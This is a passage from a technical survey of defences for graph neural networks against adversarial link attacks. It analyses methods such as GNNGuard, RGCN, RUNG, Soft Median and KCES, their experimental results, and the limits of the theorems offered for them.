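Training fits $a$ and $W$ to classify the labelled nodes correctly, and that objective has no term that favours neighbours resembling $u$. The exponential gives every neighbour a positive weight. Because the weights add up to 1, a hostile neighbour with a high score also reduces the weight of the genuine ones.

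In *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that GAT was the most accurate of three models on clean Cora and Citeseer, but that its accuracy fell rapidly once they added random links. Under Nettack, GAT did no better than a GCN. In *GNNGuard* (2020), Zhang and Zitnik report that GAT classified 24.5% of the attacked Cora nodes correctly and the GCN 25.0%.

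Defences therefore reduce the attention weights of links that look suspicious. For example, *A Robust graph attention network with dynamic adjusted Graph* (2020) adds a second score to GAT that favours links between nodes with similar features. Like the Jaccard filter, this relies on the fact that attacks mostly link dissimilar nodes, so weights based on similarity are likely to be small on adversarial links, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes.

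### RGCN

Zhu and colleagues based their own defence, RGCN, on uncertainty instead of similarity. Each node's hidden representation is a Gaussian distribution with a mean vector $\mu_j$ and a variance vector $v_j$. They expected the unusual messages that an attack brings in to raise a node's variance, and they gave high-variance nodes less influence:

$$\alpha_j = \exp(-\kappa v_j), \qquad \mu_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j\in N(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}}\,\big(\mu_j^{(l)}\odot\alpha_j^{(l)}\big)\,W_\mu^{(l)}\right).$$

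The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, so the model can reduce some of a node's features more than others. With $\kappa = 1$, the value Zhu and colleagues used, a feature with variance 0.1 keeps 90% of its strength and one with variance 2 keeps 14%. The model averages the variances in a similar way. Finally, it draws a random sample from each node's final distribution and uses that sample to classify the node. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that the published code differs slightly from the paper in the order of these operations.

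Node $j$ sends its message to all its neighbours with the same weight $\alpha_j$. If an attacker links the target to a low-variance node of another class, that node's message arrives at almost full strength. In the first round of message passing, the variances depend only on each node's own features, so they cannot indicate that a link is out of place.

Zhu and colleagues compared RGCN with a GCN and GAT on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, averaging results over ten runs. On the clean graphs, RGCN's accuracy was 82.8%, 71.2% and 79.1%, within about 1.5 points of the better of the other two. They then added random links, up to as many as the graph already had, and attacked individual nodes with Nettack and with an evasion attack that uses reinforcement learning. RGCN was the most accurate of the three in all these tests, although all three lost accuracy quickly when Nettack changed the target's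 own links. Turning off the variance weights ($\kappa = 0$) made RGCN less accurate under random links, and the gap widened as more links were added.

As in Jin and colleagues' Nettack tests, all the targets had more than ten links. When Zhang and Zitnik attacked a broader selection of nodes on Cora, RGCN classified 21.5% of them correctly, fewer than the undefended GCN did. They suggest that the Gaussian layer cannot absorb the effect of adversarial links when all of them surround one node.

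### GNNGuard

GNNGuard is an add-on that replaces the way an existing GNN treats neighbours with similarity-based weights. It takes four steps in each layer.

It first computes the cosine similarity between the representations of the two linked nodes, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common:

$$s_{uv} = \frac{h_u\cdot h_v}{\|h_u\|\,\|h_v\|}.$$

It then normalises the similarities within each neighbourhood. With $\hat N_u$ the number of neighbours whose similarity to $u$ is not zero,

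$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w\in N(u)} s_{uw}}\cdot\frac{\hat N_u}{\hat N_u+1} \quad (v\neq u), \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{\hat N_u+1}.$$

Suppose node $u$ has two neighbours with similarity 0.9 each and a third, added by an attacker, with similarity 0.2. The similarities add up to 2 and $\hat N_u = 3$, so each similar neighbour gets a weight of $0.9/2\times 3/4 \approx 0.34$ and the attacker's gets $0.2/2\times 3/4 = 0.075$.

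| Node | Similarity to $u$ | Weight in a plain mean | GNNGuard weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ itself | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First similar neighbour | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Second similar neighbour | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Hostile neighbour | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.075 |

If the first three nodes score 1 and the hostile one scores −4, as in the earlier averaging example, the plain mean is −0.25 and the target node changes class. With GNNGuard's weights, the mean is 0.63 and the node keeps its class. But even with small weights, the effects of several hostile links add up. A second similar link lowers the mean to 0.27, and a third lowers it to −0.04, which changes the node's class.

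In the third step, GNNGuard deletes links. The weights $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$ usually differ because the two ends have different neighbourhoods. A small learned function maps the pair to a number between 0 and 1, and GNNGuard sets the weight to zero if that number is below a threshold (0.5 in the experiments). This step matters because normalisation keeps only the ratios between similarities, so a node with a single neighbour gives it a weight of 1/2 whether the similarity is 0.9 or 0.1.

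Cutting many links between one layer and the next can destabilise training, so the last step mixes in the previous layer's weight:

$$\omega_{uv}^{(k)} = \beta\,\omega_{uv}^{(k-1)} + (1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha_{uv}^{(k)}.$$

Here $\hat\alpha$ is the weight after pruning, and $\beta$ is the learned memory coefficient, between 0 and 1. If $\beta = 0.4$ and GNNGuard prunes the hostile link only in the second layer, the link still has a weight of $0.4\times 0.075 = 0.03$ there.

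Zhang and Zitnik combined GNNGuard with five kinds of GNN and tested it on Cora, Citeseer, a 31,971-node version of OGB-arXiv and Disease Pathway, a network of interacting human proteins. They used Nettack to attack 40 target nodes that the model had classified correctly, allowing as many changes per target as it had links, and retrained the model after each attack. When they combined GNNGuard with a GCN, the percentages of targets classified correctly were as follows.

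| Graph | No defence | RGCN | Jaccard-GCN | SVD-GCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 25.0 | 21.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 70.5 |
| Citeseer | 17.5 | 23.0 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 72.0 |
| OGB-arXiv | 23.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 | 37.0 | 42.5 |
| Disease Pathway | 21.5 | 31.5 | 34.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 |

Zhang and Zitnik conclude that GNNGuard restores accuracy to about its level before the attack, but they compare accuracy on the targeted nodes with clean accuracy on the whole test set, which is 82.6% for the GCN on Cora. The model had classified every target correctly before the attack, so its accuracy on those nodes was 100%. This mismatch explains how one GNN with GNNGuard could score 84.5% on Citeseer under an indirect attack and 72.6% with no attack.

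Against Metattack, the advantage was smaller. When the attack changed 20% of Cora's links, the GCN's accuracy was 57.8% without a defence, 68.4% with the Jaccard filter and 71.4% with GNNGuard. When the attack changed 5% of links, GNNGuard added only half a point. Zhang and Zitnik report that GNNGuard beat the other defences in 19 of 20 combinations of model and graph, but their full table shows 17. On clean graphs, GNNGuard raised or lowered accuracy by less than two points.

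None of these attacks was designed to account for GNNGuard. The defence did hold up in an independent test of ordinary attacks with one changed link. Ngo and colleagues found that Nettack fooled it on 6.8% of Cora targets, compared with 29.6% for the GCN.

### RUNG

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, derived their weights from robust statistics, the study of estimates that survive bad data. Their model, RUNG, first computes a representation $f_i^{(0)}$ for each node from its features alone. It then looks for new representations that minimise

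$$\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\rho_\gamma(y_{ij}) + \lambda\sum_i \|f_i - f_i^{(0)}\|^2, \qquad y_{ij} = \|g_i - g_j\|, \quad g_i = d_i^{-1/2} f_i,$$

where $E$ is the set of links and $d_i$ is the number of links at node $i$. The first sum pulls linked nodes together, and the second keeps each node near its starting point. The penalty $\rho_\gamma$ determines how hard a distant neighbour pulls. RUNG uses the minimax concave penalty, which statisticians developed for selecting variables:

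$$\rho_\gamma(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y<\gamma,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

Beyond the distance $\gamma$ the penalty is flat, so moving the two nodes closer together gains nothing until they are within $\gamma$ of each other. The weight of a link is the derivative of the penalty with respect to $y^2$, which works out as

$$w_{ij} = \frac12\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{y_{ij}}-\frac{1}{\gamma}\right).$$

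The paper's main text leaves out the factor ½, which has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. Each layer of RUNG then updates every node by

$$f_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_{j\in N(i)} w_{ij}\, f_j/\sqrt{d_i d_j} + \lambda f_i^{(0)}}{\sum_{j\in N(i)} w_{ij}/d_i + \lambda}.$$

Hou and colleagues proved that this update never increases the quantity being minimised. This result concerns the algorithm's convergence and does not guarantee any prediction under attack.

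The squared penalty $\rho(y)=y^2$ leads to a GCN, or to a closely related model when $\lambda>0$. The absolute penalty $\rho(y)=y$ leads to a family of earlier robust models, which approximately includes those that replace the mean with a median. The table compares the weights when $\gamma = 3$, the value Hou and colleagues used for their reported results.

| Distance $y$ | Squared penalty | Absolute penalty | RUNG |
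|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |

A neighbour's pull is its weight times its distance. Under the squared penalty, the pull grows with distance, so one extreme neighbour can dominate. Under the absolute penalty, the pull is ½ at every distance, so an extreme neighbour does no more harm than a moderate one, but every hostile link adds another ½. Hou and colleagues attribute the collapse of earlier robust models under large attacks to this accumulation. In RUNG, the pull shrinks to zero as distance grows.

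They tested this with adaptive attacks, running PGD directly against each model instead of a surrogate. The table shows accuracy on the attacked nodes of Cora-ML, averaged over five data splits. The budget is a percentage of the target node's number of links, and all the attacks are evasion attacks.

| Model | Clean | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
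| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| GAT | 80.7 | 30.7 | 16.0 | 11.3 | 2.0 |
| RGCN | 84.6 | 46.0 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| RUNG with absolute penalty | 84.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 14.0 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 |

RUNG is far ahead of the other graph models, but from a budget of 50% upwards it does about as well as a network that ignores the links. On Citeseer at the largest budget, it scored 61.3% against that network's 69.3%. Under heavy attack, RUNG therefore mostly avoids harm from the links but gains little from them. The results vary by five to eleven points between splits, so the smaller differences in the table are unreliable. Hou and colleagues chose $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ for the best robustness that left clean accuracy nearly unchanged, while the other models' defence settings came from their original papers.

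Results were similar under global attacks. After an adaptive attack changed 40% of Cora-ML's links, RUNG had 65.1% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for the GCN and 65.0% for the network without links. RUNG's accuracy was nearly 13 points higher, at 77.9%, when the attacker used a GCN as a surrogate. On OGB-arXiv, with PR-BCD changing 10% of the links, RUNG reached 61.2% and the GCN 41.8%. When the attacker added 100 fake nodes to Citeseer, RUNG reached 51.1% and the GCN 28.1%.

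### From small weights to deletion

Giving a link zero weight is the same as pruning it, because the link then carries no message. The Jaccard filter is thus equivalent to attention with weights of 0 and 1 that are fixed before training. In RUNG, the parameter $\gamma$ sets the balance between reweighting and pruning. RUNG deletes more links as $\gamma$ shrinks, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the absolute penalty, which never quite deletes a link.

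Two differences remain. Attention recomputes its weights in every layer, so a link cut in one layer may carry a message again in the next. In RUNG, an adversarial link with weight zero still counts towards $d_i$, the target node's number of links. A higher $d_i$ reduces the genuine neighbours' share of the update and leaves the node closer to its own features.

The experiments suggest that it matters whether weights can reach zero. In the local attack at 200%, RUNG's accuracy was 69.3% with its own penalty and 14.0% with the absolute penalty, with the rest of the model unchanged. In tests by Hou and colleagues, adding a cut-off to TWIRLS, an earlier model with soft weights, raised its accuracy from 12.0% to 40.7%. In Zhang and Zitnik's tests on OGB-arXiv, a GCN with GNNGuard correctly classified 42.5% of Nettack's targets, compared with 35.0% without pruning and 40.5% without the memory.

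Attackers can also adapt to a cut-off by choosing links that fall below it. Hou and colleagues found that adaptive attacks on RUNG concentrated on links between nodes with similar representations. The defence lets these links through, but each does less damage. Lowering the cut-off $\gamma$ blocks more of them but somewhat reduces accuracy on the clean graph. At global budgets of 20% and above, the best value was near 0.5, well below the value of 3 they used throughout. A defender would have to know the size of the attack to choose the best value.

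How well the weights work also depends on the rest of the network. RUNG does all its learned transformation of the features before any message passing. When Hou and colleagues put the same weights into an ordinary GCN, which transforms the features again in every layer, accuracy at the 40% global budget fell from 65.1% to 56.5%. They attribute the drop to the extra transformations changing the distances between nodes, so that a link that looks suspicious in the first layer may look normal in the second.

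### When linked nodes normally differ

Under heterophily, weights based on similarity can help the attacker. Suppose a node's two genuine neighbours each have a similarity of 0.2 to it, and the attacker links it to a third node with similarity 0.9. GNNGuard's formula gives each genuine neighbour a weight of 0.12 and the attacker's neighbour 0.52, twice its weight in a plain mean. RUNG would fail by ignoring genuine neighbours. If they are all further away than $\gamma$, their weights are zero and the update returns $f_i^{(0)}$, the representation from the node's own features. This is safe until the attacker links the node to a similar one, but it loses any useful information from the genuine links. Hou and colleagues left heterophilous graphs to future work.

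To address this, Zhang and Zitnik changed the measure of similarity. They built artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes, made of cycles with small house shapes attached, in which each node's label was its position in the structure. The nodes had no features, and GNNGuard compared them by counts of the small patterns around them, such as triangles and stars. Nettack reduced the GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to 38.5%. GNNGuard raised it back to 71.5%, compared with 59.5% for SVD-GCN. This shows that the method works when the defender knows which kind of similarity goes with the labels, which was obvious in these graphs because the labels were themselves structural.

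Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GJDNet*, tried to do without that knowledge. They found that attacks tend to reverse a graph's usual pattern, adding links between dissimilar nodes under homophily and between similar nodes under heterophily. Their model projects each node's features into several smaller spaces (three in the experiments) and computes a cosine similarity $S_{ij}^{(k)}$ for each link in each space $k$. It then looks for neighbours that are unusual for their neighbourhood, in either direction, and keeps only those with

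$$\big|S_{ij}^{(k)}-\tau_i^{(k)}\big| < \varepsilon.$$

The reference point $\tau_i^{(k)}$ is the median similarity in the neighbourhood when a few very low values pull the mean down, and the mean otherwise. Over several rounds, the remaining neighbours update the node's representation through two sets of attention weights, one normalised over the receiver's neighbours and one over the sender's. A final step combines the messages in each space:

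$$Z^{(k)} = \big(R^{(k)}\odot A\big)H^{(k)}, \qquad R_{ij}^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(S_{ij}^{(k)})}{\sum_{l}\exp(S_{ij}^{(l)})}.$$

The matrix $H^{(k)}$ holds the updated representations, and the model joins the results $Z^{(k)}$ into one vector per node. For each link, the weights $R_{ij}^{(k)}$ sum to 1 across the spaces, so a hostile neighbour has the same total weight in this step as a genuine one, and only the split across spaces differs. The step also uses the similarities computed before the filter, so a neighbour that the filter excluded can still send a message. The filter worked best on Cora when it skipped nodes with fewer than seven links, and the average Cora node has about four.

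GJDNet also changes the classifier. Training draws the nodes of each class towards a common centre and pushes the centres apart. The model then assigns a node to the nearest centre whose surrounding sphere contains it, and rejects nodes that lie outside every sphere.

Cui and colleagues attacked eight graphs with Min-Max, a global attack that searches for the link changes that most increase the model's loss. The first four graphs in the table are homophilous and the last four heterophilous. The figures are percentage accuracy on the clean graph and under attack with a 25% budget, averaged over ten runs.

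| Graph | GCN | GJDNet | Best other method at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.3 → 73.9 | 85.6 → 77.7 | 75.2 |
| Citeseer | 72.3 → 67.7 | 76.5 → 70.1 | 70.0 |
| PubMed | 85.9 → 62.5 | 88.2 → 68.0 | 77.1 |
| Amazon Photo | 86.7 → 64.5 | 96.4 → 74.9 | 71.4 |
| Cornell | 34.2 → 30.1 | 55.0 → 46.5 | 45.7 |
| Texas | 46.4 → 41.6 | 66.7 → 60.5 | 53.8 |
| Wisconsin | 40.5 → 36.5 | 61.4 → 57.2 | 56.2 |
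| Actor | 26.1 → 25.0 | 33.4 → 28.6 | 28.4 |

At the 25% attack level, GJDNet has the highest accuracy on every graph except PubMed, where SimPGCN, a model that also passes messages between nodes with similar features, scores nine points higher. But GJDNet already has much of its lead on the clean graphs. It lost fewer points to the attack than the plain GCN on only three of the eight graphs (Cora, PubMed and Amazon Photo), although the GCN had little accuracy to lose on Actor, where it started at 26%.

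The attack was also fairly mild. It left the GCN with 73.9% accuracy on Cora, whereas Metattack cut a GCN to 47.5% at the same budget in Jin and colleagues' tests of Pro-GNN. Cui and colleagues did not design an attack against GJDNet, compare it with GNNGuard or RUNG, or explain how they treated rejected nodes when calculating accuracy. They give no result on the heterophilous graphs for a network that ignores the links, so it is unclear whether GJDNet learned anything useful from the links there or mainly limited the harm they did. Three of those graphs have only 183 to 251 nodes.

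## Theorems offered for defences without a certificate

The defences described so far are supported mainly by experiments. Others come with theorems about robustness or error, and their designers call them principled or theoretically grounded. A certificate directly guarantees a node's predicted class under a given edge budget, whereas these theorems bound other quantities, some only loosely related to that guarantee.

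### Soft Medoid and Soft Median

To limit the pull of extreme inputs, Geisler and colleagues in 2020 replaced the mean in message passing with the Soft Medoid, which gives most weight to inputs near the centre of the neighbourhood. For the messages $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that reach a node, including its own,

$$t(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{i=1}^n s_i x_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_j \|x_j-x_i\|\right)}{\sum_q \exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_j\|x_j-x_q\|\right)}.$$

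The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the weights fall with distance. As $T$ approaches zero, the function picks out the medoid, the input with the smallest total distance to the others. As $T$ grows, it approaches the mean.

The theorem concerns the breakdown point, the smallest share of inputs that an attacker must replace to move the result arbitrarily far. For the mean this is $1/n$, a single input. Geisler and colleagues proved that for the Soft Medoid it is

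$$\varepsilon^* = \frac1n\left\lfloor\frac{n+1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

at every finite temperature, which tends to one half as $n$ grows. The reason is easiest to see when all the clean inputs sit at zero and the attacker puts all the hostile ones at distance $p$. The weight of a hostile input relative to a clean one is then $\exp(-(n_{\text{clean}}-n_{\text{hostile}})\,p/T)$. If the clean inputs are in the majority, this weight shrinks exponentially while the distance grows only linearly, so the hostile inputs' contribution vanishes as $p$ increases.

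In the earlier averaging example, a node with two neighbours has the scores 1, 1, 1 and −4 after one hostile link. The mean is negative, but the median is still 1.

| Hostile links added | Mean | Median | Soft Medoid, $T=1$ | Soft Medoid, $T=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.16 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.94 |
| 3 | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
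| 4 | −1.86 | −4.00 | −3.97 | −1.92 |

The third hostile link produces a tie between clean and hostile inputs, and the node changes class under every method. From the fourth link on, the median is further from the truth than the mean, because the attacker supplies the majority of the inputs. A node with ten neighbours would keep its class until the eleventh hostile link, but the average Cora node has about four links, so five hostile ones are enough. Deleting a genuine link moves the node as far towards a tie as adding a hostile one.

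The last column shows a more basic limitation: one added link changes the class at $T=100$, even though the breakdown point is the same as at $T=1$. The theorem guarantees only that the shift is finite, which allows a shift from 1 to −0.16. If the hostile node scored −1,000 instead of −4, the Soft Medoid at $T=100$ would ignore it and return almost exactly 1. Extreme outliers are therefore easier to resist than moderate ones, but the existing nodes available to an attacker usually have moderate scores. Geisler and colleagues note that one could in principle bound the size of the shift, but they left the derivation out of scope.

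In a GNN the links carry weights, and the theorem then requires the hostile inputs' total weight to be smaller than the clean inputs' total. With a GCN's degree weights, one link can violate this condition. Suppose the target has two well-connected neighbours with $\tilde d = 100$ each, and the attacker links it to a new account with no other links. The target's own message has weight 0.25 and its two neighbours' messages have weight 0.05 each, so the clean total is 0.35, which is less than the new account's weight of 0.354. The theorem also covers only one round of message passing. In the second round, a neighbour's message may already be corrupted, even if the attacker never touched the target's own links.

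The Soft Medoid compares every pair of inputs, which is slow for nodes with many neighbours. In 2021 Geisler and colleagues proposed the Soft Median, which first takes the median $\bar x$ of each feature separately and then weights each input by its distance from that point:

$$s_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|\bar x - x_i\|}{T\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of features. It has the same breakdown point and needs less memory, which allowed them to defend even their 111-million-node graph. There, an attacker who could change a quarter as many links as the target had succeeded about 90% of the time against the undefended model and about 30% against the defended one.

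They also measured how far an actual attack moved the representations. When a PGD attack changed 25% of the links, the representations moved about 20% less with the Soft Median than with a GCN's weighted sum. That gain is modest, given that the Soft Median raises the breakdown point from zero to the highest possible value.

The effect on accuracy was larger. Geisler and colleagues attacked an undefended GCN on Cora-ML with PR-BCD, changing 10% of the links, and transferred the attack to the other models. The GCN's accuracy was 64.5%, the Soft Medoid's 76.1%, and the Soft Median's 75.2% or 77.0%, depending on the underlying model. Part of the gain comes from these underlying models, which replace the original links with scores based on random walks. Without the robust aggregation they reached 67.4% and 70.0%, so the aggregation added seven to nine points. Attacks built against the Soft Median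 are a harder test. Geisler and colleagues warn that the breakdown point does not prove adversarial robustness, and they recommend checking the defence with attacks and certificates. Smoothed versions of the Soft Medoid and Soft Median do have certificates, but the certificates come from the smoothing.

### Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization

*Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* starts from a different kind of theorem, a bound on test error. The method, KCES, first averages each node's features with its neighbours', using a GCN's weights, and scales the result to length 1. Writing $\tilde x_i$ for the result at node $i$, it computes a similarity for every pair of nodes,

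$$H_{ij} = \frac{\tilde x_i^\top\tilde x_j\,\big(\pi-\arccos(\tilde x_i^\top\tilde x_j)\big)}{2\pi},$$

and from these the graph kernel complexity of a set of labels $y$:

$$\mathrm{GKC}(H,y) = \frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes. The complexity is low when nodes with similar averaged features have the same label. For two nodes whose averaged features have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the complexity is 2.3 if both labels are 1 and 17.5 if one is 1 and the other is −1. A link between nodes of different classes mixes their features, which tends to raise the complexity.

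The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected test error is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{GKC}(H,y)} + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(N/(\lambda_0\delta)\big)}{N}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_0$ is a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of $H$. It applies to a two-layer ReLU network that aggregates the graph once, trains only its first layer and is extremely wide. In a companion theorem on training error, the required width grows with the seventh power of $N$, which for Cora is about $10^{24}$. The experiments used hidden layers of 16 or 32 units.

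KCES then scores each link by how much the complexity changes when the link is removed:

$$\mathrm{KC}(i,j) = \big|\mathrm{GKC}(H,\hat y) - \mathrm{GKC}(H_{-(i,j)},\hat y)\big|.$$

Most true labels are unknown, so $\hat y$ contains numerical codes for clusters that $k$-means finds in the averaged features. KCES deletes the highest-scoring links, using validation data to choose what share of links to delete, from 10% to 90%.

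The theorem does not justify this rule. Because of the absolute value, a link whose removal lowers the complexity from 4 to 1, tightening the error bound, has the same score as one whose removal raises it from 4 to 7, loosening the bound. A corollary covers the model trained without the link, but its bound, $\sqrt{\mathrm{GKC}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{KC}(i,j)}$ plus the small term, loosens as the score rises.

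The case for deleting high-scoring links is therefore experimental. In the KCES experiments, Metattack shifted the scores upwards. Deleting the highest-scoring links from the attacked graphs preserved or improved accuracy, deleting the lowest-scoring links reduced it substantially, and deleting links at random gave results in between. The table shows percentage accuracy with a GCN when Metattack had changed up to 25% of the links before training. AirGNN is an earlier defence that adjusts how much each node relies on its neighbours.

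| Graph | GCN, attacked | Best other defence, attacked | KCES, attacked | KCES, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 53.1 | 75.3 (Jaccard-GCN) | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| Citeseer | 57.6 | 70.1 (Jaccard-GCN) | 71.9 | 73.0 |
| PubMed | 46.1 | 84.8 (AirGNN) | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| Polblogs | 63.1 | 81.3 (SVD-GCN) | 82.7 | 96.0 |
| Flickr | 36.9 | 75.9 (AirGNN) | 76.6 | 76.3 |

The lead is large on Cora and under two points elsewhere. In a separate test on Cora that varied the number of clusters, KCES reached 79.9% to 81.3%, somewhat below the main result. On Flickr, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 76.3% without any attack. Many of the original links were evidently hurting the classifier, and much of the gain under attack probably comes from deleting them. KCES also scales well. It took 6 seconds on PubMed, including training, compared with over two hours for Pro-GNN. On OGB-arXiv, it reached 58.6% after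 PR-BCD changed 10% of the links, down from 69.3% on the clean graph. None of the attacks was designed to keep the KCES scores of the links it added low.

Even a tight version of the error bound would not protect a particular node. An average error of 5% over 1,000 nodes allows 50 mistakes, and the attacker's target could be one of them. The bound also assumes that the graph is fixed and that the features and labels are drawn at random. An attacker instead looks at the features and labels, then chooses the links that do the most damage. Metattack works this way, so the graph it produces violates the bound's assumption.

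### Bounds on expected robustness

Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, bounds the effect of perturbations directly. The thesis defines a model's expected vulnerability as the probability that a perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ moves the output by more than a threshold $\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_\varepsilon[f] = P\big(\|f(\tilde G,\tilde X)-f(G,X)\|>\sigma\big).$$

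For a GCN with $L$ layers and an attack on the links, the theorem states that this probability is at most

$$\gamma = \frac{\varepsilon\,\|X\|\;\Pi\,(1+L\,\Pi)}{\sigma}, \qquad \Pi = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\|W^{(\ell)}\|.$$

The norms are spectral norms (largest singular values), and the proof assumes that each weight matrix has a norm of at least 1. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the spectral norm of the change in the normalised adjacency matrix, not the number of links changed. The same number of changes can produce different values of $\varepsilon$, depending on the degrees of the nodes involved.

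A small probability of this kind is weak protection against an attacker who searches for the worst case. Abbahaddou estimates the vulnerability by drawing perturbations uniformly at random. If only one of Cora's 3.7 million pairs of nodes were harmful to link, a random draw would almost never pick it, but an attacker could find it and succeed every time. The thesis includes a lemma that expected robustness implies worst-case robustness, but an average over random draws cannot support that conclusion.

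The theorem's proof, however, contains a stronger result than the theorem. It first shows that no perturbation within the budget can move the output by more than $\gamma\sigma$, then applies Markov's inequality, which uses the average of a non-negative quantity to limit how often it can exceed a threshold. The second step adds nothing, because if $\gamma$ is below 1, the first step already rules out every change larger than $\sigma$, so the probability is zero. If $\gamma$ is 1 or more, the theorem only limits the probability to at most 1, which is true of any probability.

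The first step could in principle certify a node, but the bound is too large. If the top class leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, the node keeps its class as long as its scores move by less than $m/\sqrt2$. For example, a two-layer GCN might have weight norms of 1 and run on a graph where every node has four links and a feature vector of length 1. Adding one link creates an entry of 1/6 in the normalised matrix, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.17. The norm $\|X\|$ grows with the graph, and for 2,708 nodes with an average cosine similarity of 0.04 it is above 10. The bound then allows the output to move by at least 5, but a node's score vector in this network has a length of only about 1, so the bound cannot certify any node against even a single added link.

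The thesis uses a related theorem about feature attacks to motivate a defence called GCORN, which pushes each weight matrix towards orthonormality so that its norm stays close to 1. Abbahaddou also tested GCORN against attacks that changed 10% of the links. It was the most accurate of seven models in 8 of 12 combinations of attack and graph. Under Metattack on Cora, its accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 73.0% for the GCN and 75.4% for Jaccard-GCN. On PubMed, its accuracy was 71.8%, compared with 84.8% for GNNGuard.

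### The separation principle

Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, solve a worst-case problem exactly, but for attacks on features. They remove the nonlinearity from an $L$-layer GCN, so that a change $\Delta X$ in the features moves the output by $\hat A^L\,\Delta X\,W$. Here $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix with self-links and $W = W^{(0)}\cdots W^{(L-1)}$ is the product of the weight matrices. With $\lambda_1$ the largest eigenvalue of $WW^\top$ and $w_1$ its unit eigenvector, the theorem states that an optimal solution of

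$$\max_{\Delta X}\ \|\hat A^L\,\Delta X\,W\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\Delta X\|_F^2\le B$$

is

$$\Delta X^\star = \sqrt B\;\frac{\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1}{\|\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1\|_2}\;w_1^\top,$$

and that the maximum is $\lambda_1 B$. The symbol $\mathbf 1$ stands for a vector of ones. The solution separates into one factor that depends only on the graph and one that depends only on the weights. The attacker moves every node's features in the same direction, $w_1$, and moves node $i$ by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\tilde d_i}$, so well-connected nodes change most. The graph factor is the eigenvector of $\hat A$ with eigenvalue 1, the largest it has, which is why the signal passes through any number of layers without shrinking.

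This implies nothing for an edge budget, because the links stay fixed. Mafi and colleagues leave edge changes to future work. The theorem also measures the combined change in all the nodes' scores, which can occur without changing any node's class.

The result does not fully hold for a real GCN, even for features. The linear model's maximum is not always an upper bound for the network with its nonlinearity restored, although Mafi and colleagues argue that it is. One counterexample is a single node with one feature $x$, first-layer weights (1, −1) and second-layer weights (1, 1). The linear model always outputs zero because the two paths cancel, but with ReLU the output is $|x|$, which the attacker can change.

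During training, SepAT, the defence that follows from the theorem, penalises changes in the output when the features move along $\pm\Delta X^\star$. Against the matching attack, it raised accuracy from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on Citeseer, but only from 40.6% to 42.6% on PubMed. Mafi and colleagues did not test it against adaptive attacks in other directions.

They also decided against simply penalising large weights, because smaller weights shrink the attacker's effect and the margins between classes by the same factor. This reason applies to Abbahaddou's bound as well. In a two-layer GCN without bias terms, halving two weight matrices of norm 2 lowers $\gamma$ by a factor of 12 at a fixed $\sigma$. It also divides every score by four, so every node keeps the class it had, both on the clean graph and on any attacked version of it. To help, a defence has to change the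 weights in some other way, as GCORN may do by evening out their singular values.

### What each theorem bounds

Only the bound inside Abbahaddou's proof covers every link change within a budget for a GCN with its nonlinearity intact.

| Theorem | What it bounds | What is missing for one prediction under an edge budget |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Medoid, Soft Median | One aggregation step: the shift is finite while clean inputs outweigh hostile ones | The size of the shift, and its effect through later layers |
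| KCES | Average test error of a very wide network | Any statement about a particular node or a chosen set of links |
| Expected robustness | Expected damage: the probability of a large change in the output | A conversion from links to $\varepsilon$, and a bound small enough to compare with the node's margin |
| Separation principle | The worst case for feature changes in a linear GCN | Link changes, the nonlinearity and the node's margin |

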